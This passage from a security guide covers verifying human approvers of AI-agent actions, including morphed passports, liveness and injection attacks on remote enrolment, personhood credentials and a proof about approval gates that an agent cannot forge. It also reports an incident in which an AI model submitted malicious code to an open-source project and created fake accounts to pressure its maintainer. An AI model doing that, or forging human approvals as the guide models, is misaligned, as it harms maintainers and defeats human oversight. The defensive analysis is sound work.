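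Germany has moved towards the first option. In 2020, the government adopted a law requiring people to have their passport photograph taken at the passport office or by a photographer who submits it digitally, according to Biometric Update's *Germany bans passport photo morphing to prevent biometric spoofs at border checks*. By the time of the 2025 workshop, the state-owned printer Bundesdruckerei had installed its capture devices at around 5,500 locations. Each device records a one-second video and selects the best image, and staff must be able to see the devices at all times. In August 2025, offices still took only about half of the photographs on site, and the rest came from a digital camera, a scan or the cloud.

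The company benefits from such reforms only gradually. A German passport issued under the old rules can remain valid for up to ten years, and some approvers will hold passports from countries that still accept applicants' own pictures. Ngan and Grother suggest that a busy border gate might skip morph detection for passports from countries with secure photo capture, to reduce false alarms. With 20 people to check, skipping some would save the company almost no work, so it may as well check everyone.

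The company can, however, control the photograph it uses for all later identity checks. When each member of the finance staff enrols, the examiner should take a live photograph with the company's own camera and store it as the reference. Employees shouldn't supply this photograph, even for a staff badge, because they could submit a morphed one, as they could at the passport office. The live photograph also provides the genuine picture that the differential detector requires.

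This step would stop the accomplice who comes to collect a replacement token. She can match the passport because its photograph is partly made from her face, but the live picture shows only the woman who enrolled. The accomplice would have to pass as that woman on resemblance alone. In Kramer and colleagues' campus test, strangers accepted photographs of a different person only about a third as often as morphs, even though the researchers had paired people who fitted the same general description.

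Once the company has live photographs of all 20 approvers, it can also compare each photograph with the other approvers' passports. Ngan said in May 2026 that searches of this kind could flag morphs in passport renewals when one picture strongly matches several people. The company would need only 380 extra comparisons. At NIST's maximum false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one false match would be about 4%, or higher if some of the approvers were related. If one passport matches two approvers, someone should investigate before either of them approves another payment.

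A live reference photograph can't correct a false name if the accomplice attended the original enrolment, because the photograph shows her and she will pass every later check under the other woman's name. Someone who has known the real holder for years may do better than any of these tools. People often fail to match a stranger to a photograph, as Robertson explained in his talk, but they can recognise someone they know in very different pictures. Before giving anyone authority over large payments, the company could, with the employee's permission, send the live photograph to a former manager it has found independently and ask who is in it.

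## Verifying an approver who enrols remotely

The company can photograph its six finance staff with its own camera because they come to the office. Suppose one of the nine engineers lives in another country and enrols from home. Everything the company learns about him arrives as pictures and data from a phone that he or an impostor controls.

### What each step establishes

The engineer first photographs his driving licence. Software checks the picture for the licence's security features, and the service compares the name, number and date of birth with official or commercial records. If both checks succeed, the licence is probably genuine and the details belong to a real person, but the checks don't show whether that person is the engineer.

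Next, the approver takes a selfie. The app checks that the face is centred and large enough to compare. The selfie proves nothing on its own, but the next two steps depend on it.

Liveness detection estimates whether the camera photographed a living person or a printout, screen or mask. Passive products analyse a picture or video that the phone has already taken, while active ones require an action, such as blinking or turning the head. Face comparison then estimates whether the selfie and the licence photograph show the same person. Finally, the service accepts or rejects the applicant, or passes the case to a human examiner.

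An impostor does not have to defeat every check. If he puts his own photograph on a forged licence in the engineer's name, he passes the liveness test because he is alive and the face comparison because the photograph is of him, so only the document check can stop him. If he has the engineer's real licence, he passes the document check, and the company depends on the other two to stop him.

### Why liveness detection does not stop injection

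In a presentation attack, an impostor shows a real camera something false, such as paper, a screen or a mask. These leave traces in the picture that liveness software is trained to recognise. An injection attack leaves no such traces, because the substituted video bypasses the camera. If that video is an old recording of the real engineer, the software may correctly classify it as showing a living person and still let an impostor in.

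Active liveness checks make old recordings less useful, because the recordings won't contain the movement the app asks for. They help less against software that can alter a face as the person moves. NIST lists a combination of active and passive liveness detection among its defences against injection, but neither kind establishes where the images came from, because both analyse only what the images show.

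To protect the capture path, the enrolment app can check that it is running on an ordinary, unmodified phone, accept pictures only from the built-in camera, and sign them before sending them. This gives the service some evidence that a real camera took the pictures during the session. The service still needs liveness detection, because a real camera will also photograph a mask.

This protection is weaker on the engineer's own phone than on company equipment, because whoever fully controls a device can interfere with the checks that run on it. The European specification *Policy and security requirements for trust service components providing identity proofing* (ETSI TS 119 461, 2025) allows capture on the applicant's equipment but requires the face comparison and the decision to take place in an environment that the proofing service controls.

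### What NIST requires at each level

NIST grades identity evidence as fair, strong or superior. An employee card can count as fair, a driving licence normally counts as strong, and a passport counts as superior if the service verifies the digital signature on its chip. NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* sets these rules:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where proofing happens | Remotely or on site, with or without an examiner | Same as level 1 | On site, with an examiner in the room or on video at a controlled kiosk |
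| Evidence | One document of any grade | One superior, two strong, or one strong and one fair | Same as level 2 |
| Linking the applicant to the evidence | A code sent to a validated address, a login to a related account, or a face comparison | A biometric comparison, a human's comparison of faces, a posted code, or digital credentials and accounts | A face or other biometric comparison |
| Biometric sample kept | Optional | Optional | Required |
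| First means of logging in | Registered remotely, posted, or issued on site | Same as level 1 | Issued on site with an examiner |

Level 2, which looked adequate for the engineers, doesn't guarantee that anyone compared the applicant's face with their documents. An applicant can qualify instead by returning a code posted to an address that the service has confirmed with an authoritative source. NIST considers this a reasonable deterrent to large-scale fraud, but warns that relatives, close associates and people who fraudulently redirect mail can intercept the code. Services that offer several methods must record which one each person used and make that information available to their customers. Our company should ask for this information, and should not accept a posted code as the only link between an engineer and his documents.

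If an examiner conducts the check by video, the applicant must stay in view during every step. The examiner needs training to spot manipulation, coercion and social engineering, and a way to flag possible fraud. The service must protect the session against injection and modified media. NIST's rules on forged media call for technical measures to increase confidence that the pictures came from a genuine camera, and for analysing them for signs of tampering.

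The level 3 check relies heavily on the service's control of the kiosk's camera. The examiner can be hundreds of kilometres away, but the service owns the camera and scanners, protects them from tampering, has technicians inspect them and watches the whole session. A company laptop in the engineer's kitchen doesn't meet that standard because nobody is watching the laptop itself.

### European standards and their status

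ETSI's specification has two levels, Baseline and the higher Extended. Unlike NIST, it lets people reach the higher level from home. A remote check can reach Extended if it uses automation, with or without a human examiner, but one that relies entirely on an examiner can reach only Baseline.

ETSI sets no maximum error rate for liveness detection. Each service publishes its own error-rate goals, which must be at least as good as industry best practice. The service must meet its goal for missed attacks but only "should" meet its goal for wrongly rejected people. An accredited laboratory must evaluate the liveness detection by the end of 2026 and at least every two years after that. The service must also limit how many times an applicant can retry.

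A separate specification, CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (TS 18099, 2024), describes how laboratories should test defences against injection attacks. The laboratories also check that the product still recognises legitimate users. CEN leaves presentation attacks to other standards, so a supplier needs a separate evaluation for each kind of attack, and a certificate for one is no evidence about the other.

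Laboratories are only starting to offer these injection tests widely. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports that the American laboratory iBeta began offering them in June, and that an international standard should follow in 2027. ISO's entry for that standard, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, lists it as a working draft.

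Qualified trust service providers, the firms that issue the EU's most trusted digital certificates, had until 21 May 2026 to align with the EU's revised digital identity law, according to Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes*. The article also says that Extended proofing requires high-level certification against injection. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* (2025) makes ETSI's 2025 text the reference standard for these providers, but only from 19 August 2027. The Commission also added laboratory tests of document checks, due by the same date. ETSI is turning its specification into a full European standard, which was still a draft in July 2026, according to *ETSI TS 119 461*, a glossary entry by the supplier Innovatrics.

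None of this binds our company, which issues no such certificates. It can still write both specifications into its contract with a supplier.

### What independent tests found

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run the most detailed public tests. It keeps the products anonymous, though suppliers may reveal their own results. In the first round, testers tried 12 document checkers on 1,000 genuine and 1,000 fake identity cards, and 16 face comparison systems on pictures of 1,633 paid volunteers. They also made more than 1,200 presentation attacks on 21 liveness products, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*.

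The median liveness product missed 2% of the attacks that used screens and printouts, while one product missed 88%. Two active and two passive products stopped every attack. DHS has not published detailed results for the document checkers, but NIST's one-in-ten limit on their errors comes from this test.

DHS repeated the exercise in 2025 with minimum thresholds for each step. The table combines the document results in *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* with the liveness results in *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, both from Biometric Update.

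| Step | Products tested | Accepted enough genuine documents or people | Stopped enough forgeries or attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document check | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Active liveness | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Passive liveness | 12 | 8 | 1 |

Only one document-checking product passed on both false rejections and false acceptances. Another wrongly rejected just 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fraudulent ones. A third rejected more than 97% of genuine documents yet still accepted over 10% of fraudulent ones. These results matter to our company because only the document check can stop an impostor who has put his own face on a forged licence.

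The best passive liveness product missed 1.7% of attacks, rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine people and took 2.3 seconds. An active product that also met every threshold missed 3.3%, rejected 4.8% and took 23 seconds. The testers attacked these products by placing false objects in front of a camera, so the rates do not measure resistance to injection attacks.

Face comparison did better, with ten of the 16 systems meeting every threshold, although three wrongly rejected more than half of the genuine pairs. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that the median system's false match rate was 11 times higher when the impostor was demographically similar to the victim. Only seven systems had acceptable rates against such impostors.

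The steps look worse when combined. SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) reports that DHS evaluated 3,024 combinations of document, liveness and face comparison products. The median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users, and fewer than 1% of combinations met the targets for both security and ease of use. SAIC runs the testing laboratory and sells testing services, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise poor results. But Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans* reports a similarly bleak figure from a DHS official, who said that only 5% of combinations accepted at least 90% of genuine users.

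Much of this follows from multiplying the acceptance rates of the separate steps. If three steps each accept 77% of genuine people, and their errors are independent, about 46% of genuine people pass all three. A product whose supplier has chosen and tuned the parts to work together should do better than the median combination.

### How quickly the attacks are growing

The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) concludes that many face-swapping tools remain imperfect, but that a few can already imitate someone in real time well enough to undermine remote checks. It assessed the tools from their public documentation and did not test them, so it gives no success rate.

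Most figures on the growth of these attacks come from companies that sell defences against them. Entrust, which sells identity checks, said in its *2026 Identity Fraud Report* that deepfaked selfies had increased by 58% in 2025 and injection attacks by 40%. These figures count only the attempts Entrust detected among its own customers, so they could rise because it gained customers in riskier industries or got better at detection. They are reasonable evidence that attempts are increasing, but weak evidence of how likely an impostor is to get past our company's checks, because they leave out every attack that fooled Entrust.

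### Bank accounts and false employees

Some attacks on remote checks have succeeded. In November 2024 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, told banks that criminals had opened accounts with false identities, apparently made using generative AI, and used the accounts to launder the proceeds of other frauds. Hong Kong police said in early 2024 that fraudsters had used eight lost identity cards to make 90 loan applications and register 54 bank accounts. The police said AI-generated faces had fooled face recognition at least 20 times.

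A false approver has to get into one particular company and keep the job. North Korean IT workers have done this at hundreds of companies, though it seems much harder than opening a fraudulent bank account, where the fraudster can try many banks and abandon the account within weeks.

In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to 102 months in prison for helping North Korean IT workers. According to the Justice Department, the scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans, defrauded 309 US businesses and brought in more than $17 million. Employers sent laptops to Chapman's home, where she kept them running so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. She also shipped some of the laptops abroad.

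That scheme did not require a generated face. The workers used real people's names and an American address. NIST's first two levels allow a service to post a hardware token to a validated address, but a token posted to that address would have reached the people running the scheme as easily as the laptops did.

In June 2025, federal prosecutors in Georgia announced charges against four North Koreans, alleging that two of them used false identity documents to get remote jobs at cryptocurrency businesses, gained their employers' trust and stole more than $900,000. One allegedly took about $740,000 of that by changing the source code of two of his employer's smart contracts, the programs that controlled its funds. An engineer at our company who can approve changes to production software may have similar opportunities.

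### How to read a test certificate

Suppose a supplier shows our company a certificate stating that a laboratory attacked its product 300 times without success. If such attacks succeeded 1% of the time, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The test therefore rules out success rates above roughly 1% with 95% confidence. It doesn't rule out a rate of 0.5%, because a product with that weakness would pass about 22% of the time.

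If no attack succeeds in a test, dividing three by the number of attempts gives a rough upper limit on the true success rate. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 attempts without a success. FaceTec's *3rd Party Testing Report* (2025), a supplier's list of its own results, includes a test in which its product rejected all 48 injection attacks. By this calculation, the true success rate of such attacks could still be about 6%.

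The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble the attacks the company will face. If the 300 attempts were ten kinds of attack repeated 30 times each, the test could miss a success rate of nearly 10% for any one kind. The test doesn't measure resistance to methods the laboratory didn't try, including any that appeared later.

Even a 1% success rate is too high if an impostor can keep trying. Over 100 independent attempts, he would have a 63% chance of at least one success. With three attempts, the chance is about 3%, which is a good reason to enforce ETSI's limit on retries.

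The company should also ask how often the product wrongly rejects people at the setting used in the test, because a product can stop every attack by rejecting everyone. The certificate should also give the software version, because an update may change the results.

### Genuine people whom the checks reject

The US General Services Administration recruited 3,991 people to try five remote identity verification products on their own phones. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) found that the best product wrongly rejected 10.5% of them, three others rejected between 14% and 16%, and the worst rejected 53.1%. These rates include failures at every step of verification, from a blurred picture to a failed face comparison. They may be too low, because the analysis left out people who gave up before trying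 all five products.

One product rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than chance would explain. Another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants less often than other participants. The best product showed no significant difference between groups, so a company may not have to choose between accuracy and fairness. In the first DHS round, active liveness products wrongly rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those 46 or older.

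Some tests have had much better results. The *Identity Check Bias Evaluation Test Report* from New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs gives a rejection rate of 0.7% for the department's own system, with no significant differences between groups. But the test had only 148 volunteers, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Lighting and phone model also affect how often liveness checks reject genuine people. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine passive liveness products with 634 volunteers and three phone models. Suppliers had set their products to reject about 1% of genuine people. Seven of the nine kept rejections below 3% on every phone when staff guided the volunteers under office lighting. Only four did so when volunteers took their own selfies in an app, and one did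 in dim light. One product rejected nobody under office lighting, but in dim light it rejected 66% of people using an iPhone 14 and 4% of those using a Samsung Galaxy S22.

Howard and colleagues warn that these errors can eventually weaken security, because an organisation may loosen the settings when genuine users complain, which lets more attacks through even in good light. Our company can avoid this by telling its engineers to enrol in a bright room and choosing a product that works on their own phones.

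It should still expect some rejections. At the best rate in the American study, the product has a 63% chance of rejecting at least one of the nine engineers. If a rejected engineer can then enrol by emailing a scan of his passport, an impostor can do the same after failing the first check. The alternative should be at least as strict as that check, such as an appointment at the office.

### Remote or in person for the 20 approvers

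The finance staff are coming to the office anyway, and the five people who only approve help-page corrections can keep their ordinary company accounts, so only the nine engineers still need an enrolment method.

Remote enrolment would save up to nine journeys, and a good product may stop most casual impostors. But products performed very differently in tests, nobody has published a reliable success rate for injection attacks, and North Korean workers have used false identities to get remote technical jobs. Remote checks may be the only option an agency with a million applicants can afford, but a company with nine engineers can pay for the trips.

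It may not need all nine. Colleagues already know an engineer who worked in the office for years before moving away, so he could reasonably enrol from home through an attended video session. Anyone who was hired remotely and has never met a colleague should enrol in person before approving a software release. If he can't travel, the examiner can go to him, which ETSI counts as physical presence, or he can use a supervised kiosk. The examiner should also take the live reference photograph and hand over the token at the same appointment, so that neither depends on a postal address.

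An accomplice could attend an in-person appointment in the engineer's place and later give him the token. The company can make this harder by inviting a teammate who talks to the engineer every day. The teammate can ask about last week's work, which a stand-in would struggle to discuss.

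## Deciding whether to use proof-of-personhood credentials

Document and selfie checks are meant to establish who an approver is. Proof of personhood is meant only to provide evidence that an account belongs to a real human who doesn't already have another one. World, an identity project best known for scanning people's irises, now markets this kind of evidence to businesses that use AI agents, so our company has to decide whether to use it.

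A personhood credential shows that its holder is a person without revealing the holder's name. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets out the current version of the idea. It draws on anonymous credentials, which date from the 1980s, and on blockchain communities' attempts to stop one person from voting many times. The proposal relies on AI systems being unable to pass as people offline or forge modern cryptography.

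### One issuance and one use

Suppose our company's software uses code from an open-source project, which strangers maintain in public. The project wants each of its reviewers to have only one account, so it asks them for personhood credentials. One reviewer gets hers as follows:

1. She gives an issuer evidence, such as a passport, that she is a real person who hasn't enrolled with it before.
2. Her phone creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and sends the public one to the issuer.
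3. The issuer adds her public key to a list of valid keys, which might contain a million others. It notes that someone has used her passport number, but not which key she received.

When she opens an account with the project, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof that she holds a private key matching one of the public keys on the list. This kind of cryptographic proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so the project learns that she is on the list but not which entry is hers.

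Her phone also calculates a number called a nullifier from her private key and the project's identity, using a function that always gives the same output for the same inputs and that nobody can run backwards. The proof has to show that she calculated the nullifier correctly, or she could make up a new number each time. If she tries to open a second account, her phone produces the same nullifier and the project refuses. Her nullifier at another project is different, so the two projects can't tell that they share a reviewer, even if they compare records with the issuer.

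Adler and colleagues require that an issuer give each person at most one credential and that nobody be able to link a holder's activity across services. They also want credentials to expire, or issuers to recheck holders periodically, because people may lose, lend or sell their credentials.

*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) formally defines what an ideal system would guarantee, then constructs protocols that meet the definition. The guarantees include authenticated personhood, unlinkability across contexts and Sybil resistance, which means that one person can't pass as many. The definition calls for a "real, unique, and reputable human". Because being unique doesn't make someone reputable, the framework adds relationship credentials, which people issue to each other to record real-world dealings.

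This cryptography relies on a list that someone else has compiled. Parity, a blockchain developer, separates the cryptography, which proves that someone is on the list, from the recognition step, which has to ensure that each entry is a different person. If an issuer adds the same person twice, both of that person's keys will produce valid proofs.

The limit also applies to each issuer separately. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single institution controls who counts as a person. But someone with credentials from three issuers could open three accounts at a project that accepts all three. A project that needs an exact count should accept credentials from only one issuer.

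### How issuers decide that someone is new

| Method | What the issuer trusts at enrolment | How one person might enrol twice |
|---|---|---|
| Government documents | The state that issued the document, and the check that the applicant owns it | With a second passport, or with a fraudulent one |
| Iris or face biometrics | The scanner, and the comparison with everyone already enrolled | If the scanner accepts a false image, or the comparison misses a match |
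| Vouching | The existing members | By joining through separate social circles |
| Simultaneous gatherings | The organisers at every site | If an organiser hands out extra credentials |

Checking documents is probably the easiest method to introduce, because most governments already issue them. Tobin South, a co-author of the paper, says in MIT's *3 Questions* that people will have to appear in person or have an existing relationship with the government, such as having a tax number.

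A credential based on a passport can't be more reliable than the passport check. An accomplice who can use someone else's morphed passport could get one credential with it and another with her own passport, so the issuer would list two keys for one person. The privacy protection makes this fraud harder to find because a service that receives only the proofs has no photograph to re-examine. One person could also get two credentials without fraud, since someone with two nationalities may hold two genuine passports.

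Basing credentials on documents also lets the state decide who counts as a person. Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues observe in *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2020) that most systems in which people hold their own credentials still take their legitimacy from national ID issuers and similar institutions.

A biometric issuer can enroll people without documents, but it has to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. NIST's limit for one-to-one face comparison is at most one false match in 10,000. At that rate, a newcomer to a database of 18 million people would falsely match about 1,800 of them. Keeping the chance of wrongly rejecting her below 1% would require a rate of about one in 1.8 billion. This helps explain why a global scheme would scan irises, which are more distinctive than faces. Our company has only 20 approvers to compare, so faces are enough.

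The issuer also has to trust its scanners. Adler and colleagues warn that outsiders can't easily confirm that purpose-built hardware has no hidden backdoor. World has published the schematics of its scanner, which they think helps but doesn't fully solve the problem.

Vouching is better at showing that someone exists than that she has enrolled only once, because her colleagues and her chess club may each vouch for her without knowing that the other has. Schemes can also combine methods, and OpenVTC's technical guide, *Personhood Credential (PHC)*, lets each community choose between meeting people in person, a video call, a document check or vouching by a set number of members. A service should ask which methods the issuer used, since the format doesn't determine how reliable the credential is.

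Ford (2020), in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, discusses "pseudonym parties", where people gather at the same time in many places. The organisers close the doors and give each person one credential, relying on the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. They don't need to ask for names or scan anyone, but people who can't attend don't get a credential.

### World's numbers and products

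World, formerly Worldcoin, is by far the largest of these schemes. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded it. Its developer, Tools for Humanity, makes the Orb, a device that photographs a person's face and irises before issuing a World ID. *Personhood credentials* has three authors who worked at OpenAI, though the paper says it doesn't endorse World.

About 13 million people had verified their identities with World by June 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports 17.9 million in April 2026, only about 1.1 million of them in North America. Eightco (2026), an investor in World, said in July that an Orb had verified more than 18 million of the 39 million people who had joined the network. These totals come mostly from World or its backers. They suggest that an employer, especially one in North America,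 would have to enrol most of its staff.

World has moved from promising everyone a cryptocurrency income to selling proof of humanity to businesses. In March 2026 it introduced AgentKit, which lets agents operate on behalf of verified humans, according to Biometric Update. By April, the login company Okta and the web-hosting company Vercel were working with World on tools to verify that a human had approved certain AI actions. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that in October World introduced products for banks, which combine liveness checks, cryptographic credentials and verification of AI agents.

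World ID for Zoom, which became generally available the same month, lets people on a video call prove that they aren't deepfakes. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, reports that World is offering to put Orbs in clients' offices. The first partners include the investment firms Pantera Capital and Bain Capital. Pantera and Bain's crypto arm have bought World's token, so their interest in the product is weak evidence that it works. A call check could expose a generated face, but it wouldn't show that the caller works for our company, because a stranger with his own face and World ID would pass.

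By June 2025, Spain and Hong Kong had banned World's operations, and Germany and Argentina had investigated them. Thailand shut them down in November, according to Biometric Update. The analyst firm Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* adds Brazil, Colombia, India, Kenya, Portugal and South Korea to the countries that have investigated or banned them. Some restrictions have since ended, but a company with staff in several countries should still check the rules in each before it installs an Orb.

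### People who sell or rent out their credentials

An issuer can enrol each person exactly once and still not know who is using each credential. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026), an analysis of what it costs to control many accounts, points out that World's one-per-person guarantee holds only if people can't resell or share their credentials and automated agents can't generate them.

Reports of sales appeared in 2023, before World's full launch. CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges* relays a Chinese crypto publication's claim that people in China, where World didn't operate, were buying iris scans from residents of Cambodia, Kenya and other countries for as little as $30. World replied that the main concern was the sale of verified World IDs through third-party apps. These reports are second-hand and don't show how common the trade was, but World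 did not dispute that people were selling verified accounts.

Personhood credentials are much better at deterring someone who needs many fake people than someone who needs only one or two. If $30 was a realistic price per credential, 1,000 fake people would cost $30,000, which might deter a spammer. But a fraudster who needs one more approver to release a $2 million payment would readily pay $30.

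The best evidence on credential rental comes from Idena, a blockchain that launched in 2019. Every one to three weeks, all members had to prove they were human by solving six picture puzzles in two minutes at the same scheduled time. Software failed the puzzles, but the record ends in May 2022 and is weak evidence about current AI models. Hardly anyone could complete the test for two accounts at once, and no one managed more than three.

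Idena also discouraged outright sales of accounts. It locked 20% of each account's earnings as a deposit. The original owner could withdraw the deposit even after selling the account, and doing so cancelled the account's human status, so buyers had little reason to trust sellers.

Operators got around this by paying Idena members to keep passing the tests while the operators held their keys and ran their accounts. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) reports that by May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least about 40% of accounts, and three controlled about 19%. Idena's rewards were worth only $2 to $14 for each half-hour of work. The finding is more credible because Nikulin founded Idena and had reason to prefer a better result.

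These accounts belonged to real people who had each enrolled once and regularly verified themselves again. Approvals from two such accounts could still have reflected one operator's decision. Checking the holders more often wouldn't have helped, because they were willing to show up for the checks.

### Privacy and exclusion

Critics of biometric schemes worry most about the scans. The Conversation argued in 2023 that users have to trust World to delete or protect their data. World told Fortune that it stores no personal information or biometric data and that the verification information stays on the holder's phone. That doesn't fully settle the matter, because a system that recognises returning applicants has to keep something derived from their irises somewhere, even if it deletes the pictures. Ohlhaver and colleagues note that people can't easily change their irises after a leak.

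Adler and colleagues reply that personhood credentials don't have to use biometrics. But relying on documents instead would exclude other people. Around 850 million people have no official identification, while nearly everyone has an iris or a fingerprint. World accepts identity documents as an alternative to the Orb, but in October 2026 only people from 17 countries could use this option, according to Breckenridge and colleagues.

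Supporters also argue that the credentials could widen access, since an estimated 3.3 billion people have no official digital identity they can use online. But if a service requires a credential, anyone who can't get one or doesn't want one loses access. Even where credentials are optional, readers may start to dismiss people who post without them.

Unlinkable proofs stop services from using the credential itself to track someone, but Parity warns that network data and patterns of behaviour can still connect that person's accounts.

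The power of issuers is harder to deal with. An issuer could create false people, and a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. Adler and colleagues suggest outside audits, open-source software and a choice of issuers. A choice of issuers protects people from exclusion, but it also lets each person hold more credentials, which makes the count of people less exact. No design fully prevents both problems, so a service has to decide whether it is worse to shut out a real person or to count one twice.

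Consent is also a problem. World has paid people in tokens to enrol, and the blockchain investigator ZachXBT accuses it of targeting people in low-income countries, according to EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project*. An employee whose job depends on approving payments may also find it hard to refuse an Orb scan at the office. Our company would have to offer her another way to enrol that is good enough to use for everyone.

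### Why World's approval package falls short

World publishes a software package that holds back an agent's action until a human supplies a World ID proof. Breckenridge and colleagues examined it in October 2026 and concluded that it doesn't meet their standard, which requires an approval to show that a human saw and accepted that exact action.

The biggest gap is that the agent writes the description the approver sees in the World app, and the proof doesn't cover that description. The finance manager could read "renew a software licence for $400", confirm it, and release the $2 million payment. The company would receive a valid proof that a unique human had agreed, but no evidence of what she thought she was agreeing to.

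World also doesn't try to stop people from delegating their approvals. AgentKit is designed to connect agents to verified humans, which helps a shop that wants to know whether a real customer is behind an agent. But an approval channel needs evidence that the human made this decision. By default, the holder confirms by tapping the screen, and software can imitate a tap. The app can ask for a live selfie, but the proof doesn't record whether it did.

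These faults may be temporary. A draft specification would have the phone's secure hardware sign a record of whether a biometric check took place. If a service required this record and evidence that the app and phone were genuine, Breckenridge and colleagues think the World app could meet their standard for actions registered in advance. But registration covers a type of action rather than each message, so it might cover "pay a supplier" without fixing the amount. A planned revision of the approval package would use an ordinary World ID login, which doesn't show the action either. The app is closed-source, so the analysis relies on World's documentation, developer tools and public simulator.

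### Where counting people helps

Even a perfect version of the package would add little to what our company already has. A World ID doesn't show whether its holder can read a balance sheet or has authority to approve a payment. Choudhuri and colleagues allow credentials to carry attributes such as institutional affiliation, but the company would have to supply this from its own staff records.

To hold anyone accountable, the company would have to record which World ID belongs to the finance manager. It would then rely on its own enrolment to identify her, and the World ID would add only some evidence that she hadn't also enrolled under another name. The company can already check for duplicate enrolments by comparing the live photographs of its 20 approvers.

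Revocation would also become harder, because an issuer that keeps no record linking people to keys can't tell which key to cancel. Short expiry dates are one solution, but everyone would then have to renew often.

Counting distinct people matters more when an organisation can't enrol the people it hears from. In 2017, bots submitted nearly 18 million comments to a US government consultation on internet regulation. Online votes have the same weakness. So do open-source projects, where a maintainer may know other contributors only by their usernames. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* describes a July 2026 test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

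A personhood credential would have made that pressure easier to resist. If each account had to present one, a single operator could no longer easily pose as a crowd of supporters, and the maintainer could ignore accounts without one. The maintainer would still have to read the code, since a real and unique person can submit something malicious or approve it without reading it.

Our company doesn't need personhood credentials for any of the five actions in its approval table. It might use them if it invited the public to vote on changes to the help page, where a bought vote would do little harm. One of the company's nine engineers should review code from outside projects before release, no matter how many verified humans have endorsed it.

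## Tying the enrolled person to a device and to the exact action

When the payment system receives an approval for the $2 million payment, it has to determine from the data whether the finance manager saw that payment and agreed to it, or whether the agent produced the data itself. Many approval gates now in use get this wrong because the agent can reach the mailbox, app or stored request they depend on.

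Breckenridge and colleagues worked out what a gate needs in order to hold even when the agent controls the approver's computer. They call such a gate "inalienable human-in-the-loop" (I-HITL).

### Why the agent's computer can't carry the approval alone

Their model starts with a human, a computer and a service. In our company these are the finance manager, her laptop and the payment system. Everything she and the payment system send each other passes through the laptop. The agent may control the laptop because hostile text has misled the agent or because its own aims are wrong.

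An approval protocol has three parts. Enrolment gives the service a key for checking approvals, approval of a message gives it a proof, and verification checks the proof against the key and the message. The protocol should have two properties:

- Completeness: if everyone follows the protocol and the human approves a message, the service receives a valid proof for it.
- Approval-binding: whatever the agent does, it can't produce a valid proof for a message unless the human saw a request for that message and approved it.

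Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no protocol is both approval-binding and complete when all communication passes through a machine the agent controls. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a payment system can be approval-binding by refusing everything or complete by accepting everything.

In the proof, the agent imitates the finance manager. She starts with no secret, so what she sends depends only on the messages she receives and on whether she says yes. The agent can run a copy of her side of the protocol on the laptop, pass it those messages and set its answer to yes. The payment system then receives exactly what it would receive from a real approval. A complete protocol has to accept a real approval, so it accepts this one too, although the finance manager has seen nothing. The result would be the same even if she could do cryptography in her head.

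A password doesn't help much in practice, because the agent learns it the first time she types it on the laptop.

### When a trusted device repairs the channel

Now give the finance manager a trusted device, which the agent does not control. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that an I-HITL protocol exists if the device has a suitable connection on each side, and that otherwise none does:

- Between the device and the human, either the device can show her something the agent can't read, or she can tell the device something the agent can't forge.
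- Between the device and the service, either the service can send the device something the agent can't read, or the device can send the service something the agent can't forge.

In the paper's notation, H is the human, T the trusted device and S the service. The label ℓ_TH describes the channel from T to H, and ℓ_HT the channel in the other direction. A channel marked "auth" is authentic, so the agent may read it but can't alter or add messages. One marked "conf" is confidential, so the agent can't read it but may add messages of its own. "Sec" means both authentic and confidential. The theorem requires:

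(i) ℓ_TH ∈ {conf, sec} or ℓ_HT ∈ {auth, sec}, and

(ii) ℓ_ST ∈ {conf, sec} or ℓ_TS ∈ {auth, sec}.

The agent can impersonate the finance manager to her device if condition (i) fails, and can impersonate the device to the payment system if condition (ii) fails.

A device with a private screen but no buttons can still be used to approve a payment. It can show the payment beside a fresh random code, which the enrolled person types into the laptop. The agent can't know the code before she types it, and the device will accept it only for that payment. If the device has a button that software can't press, she can confirm on the device itself.

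The agent can still block or delay messages on every channel, so it can stop a payment she wants to make, but it can't approve one she hasn't seen.

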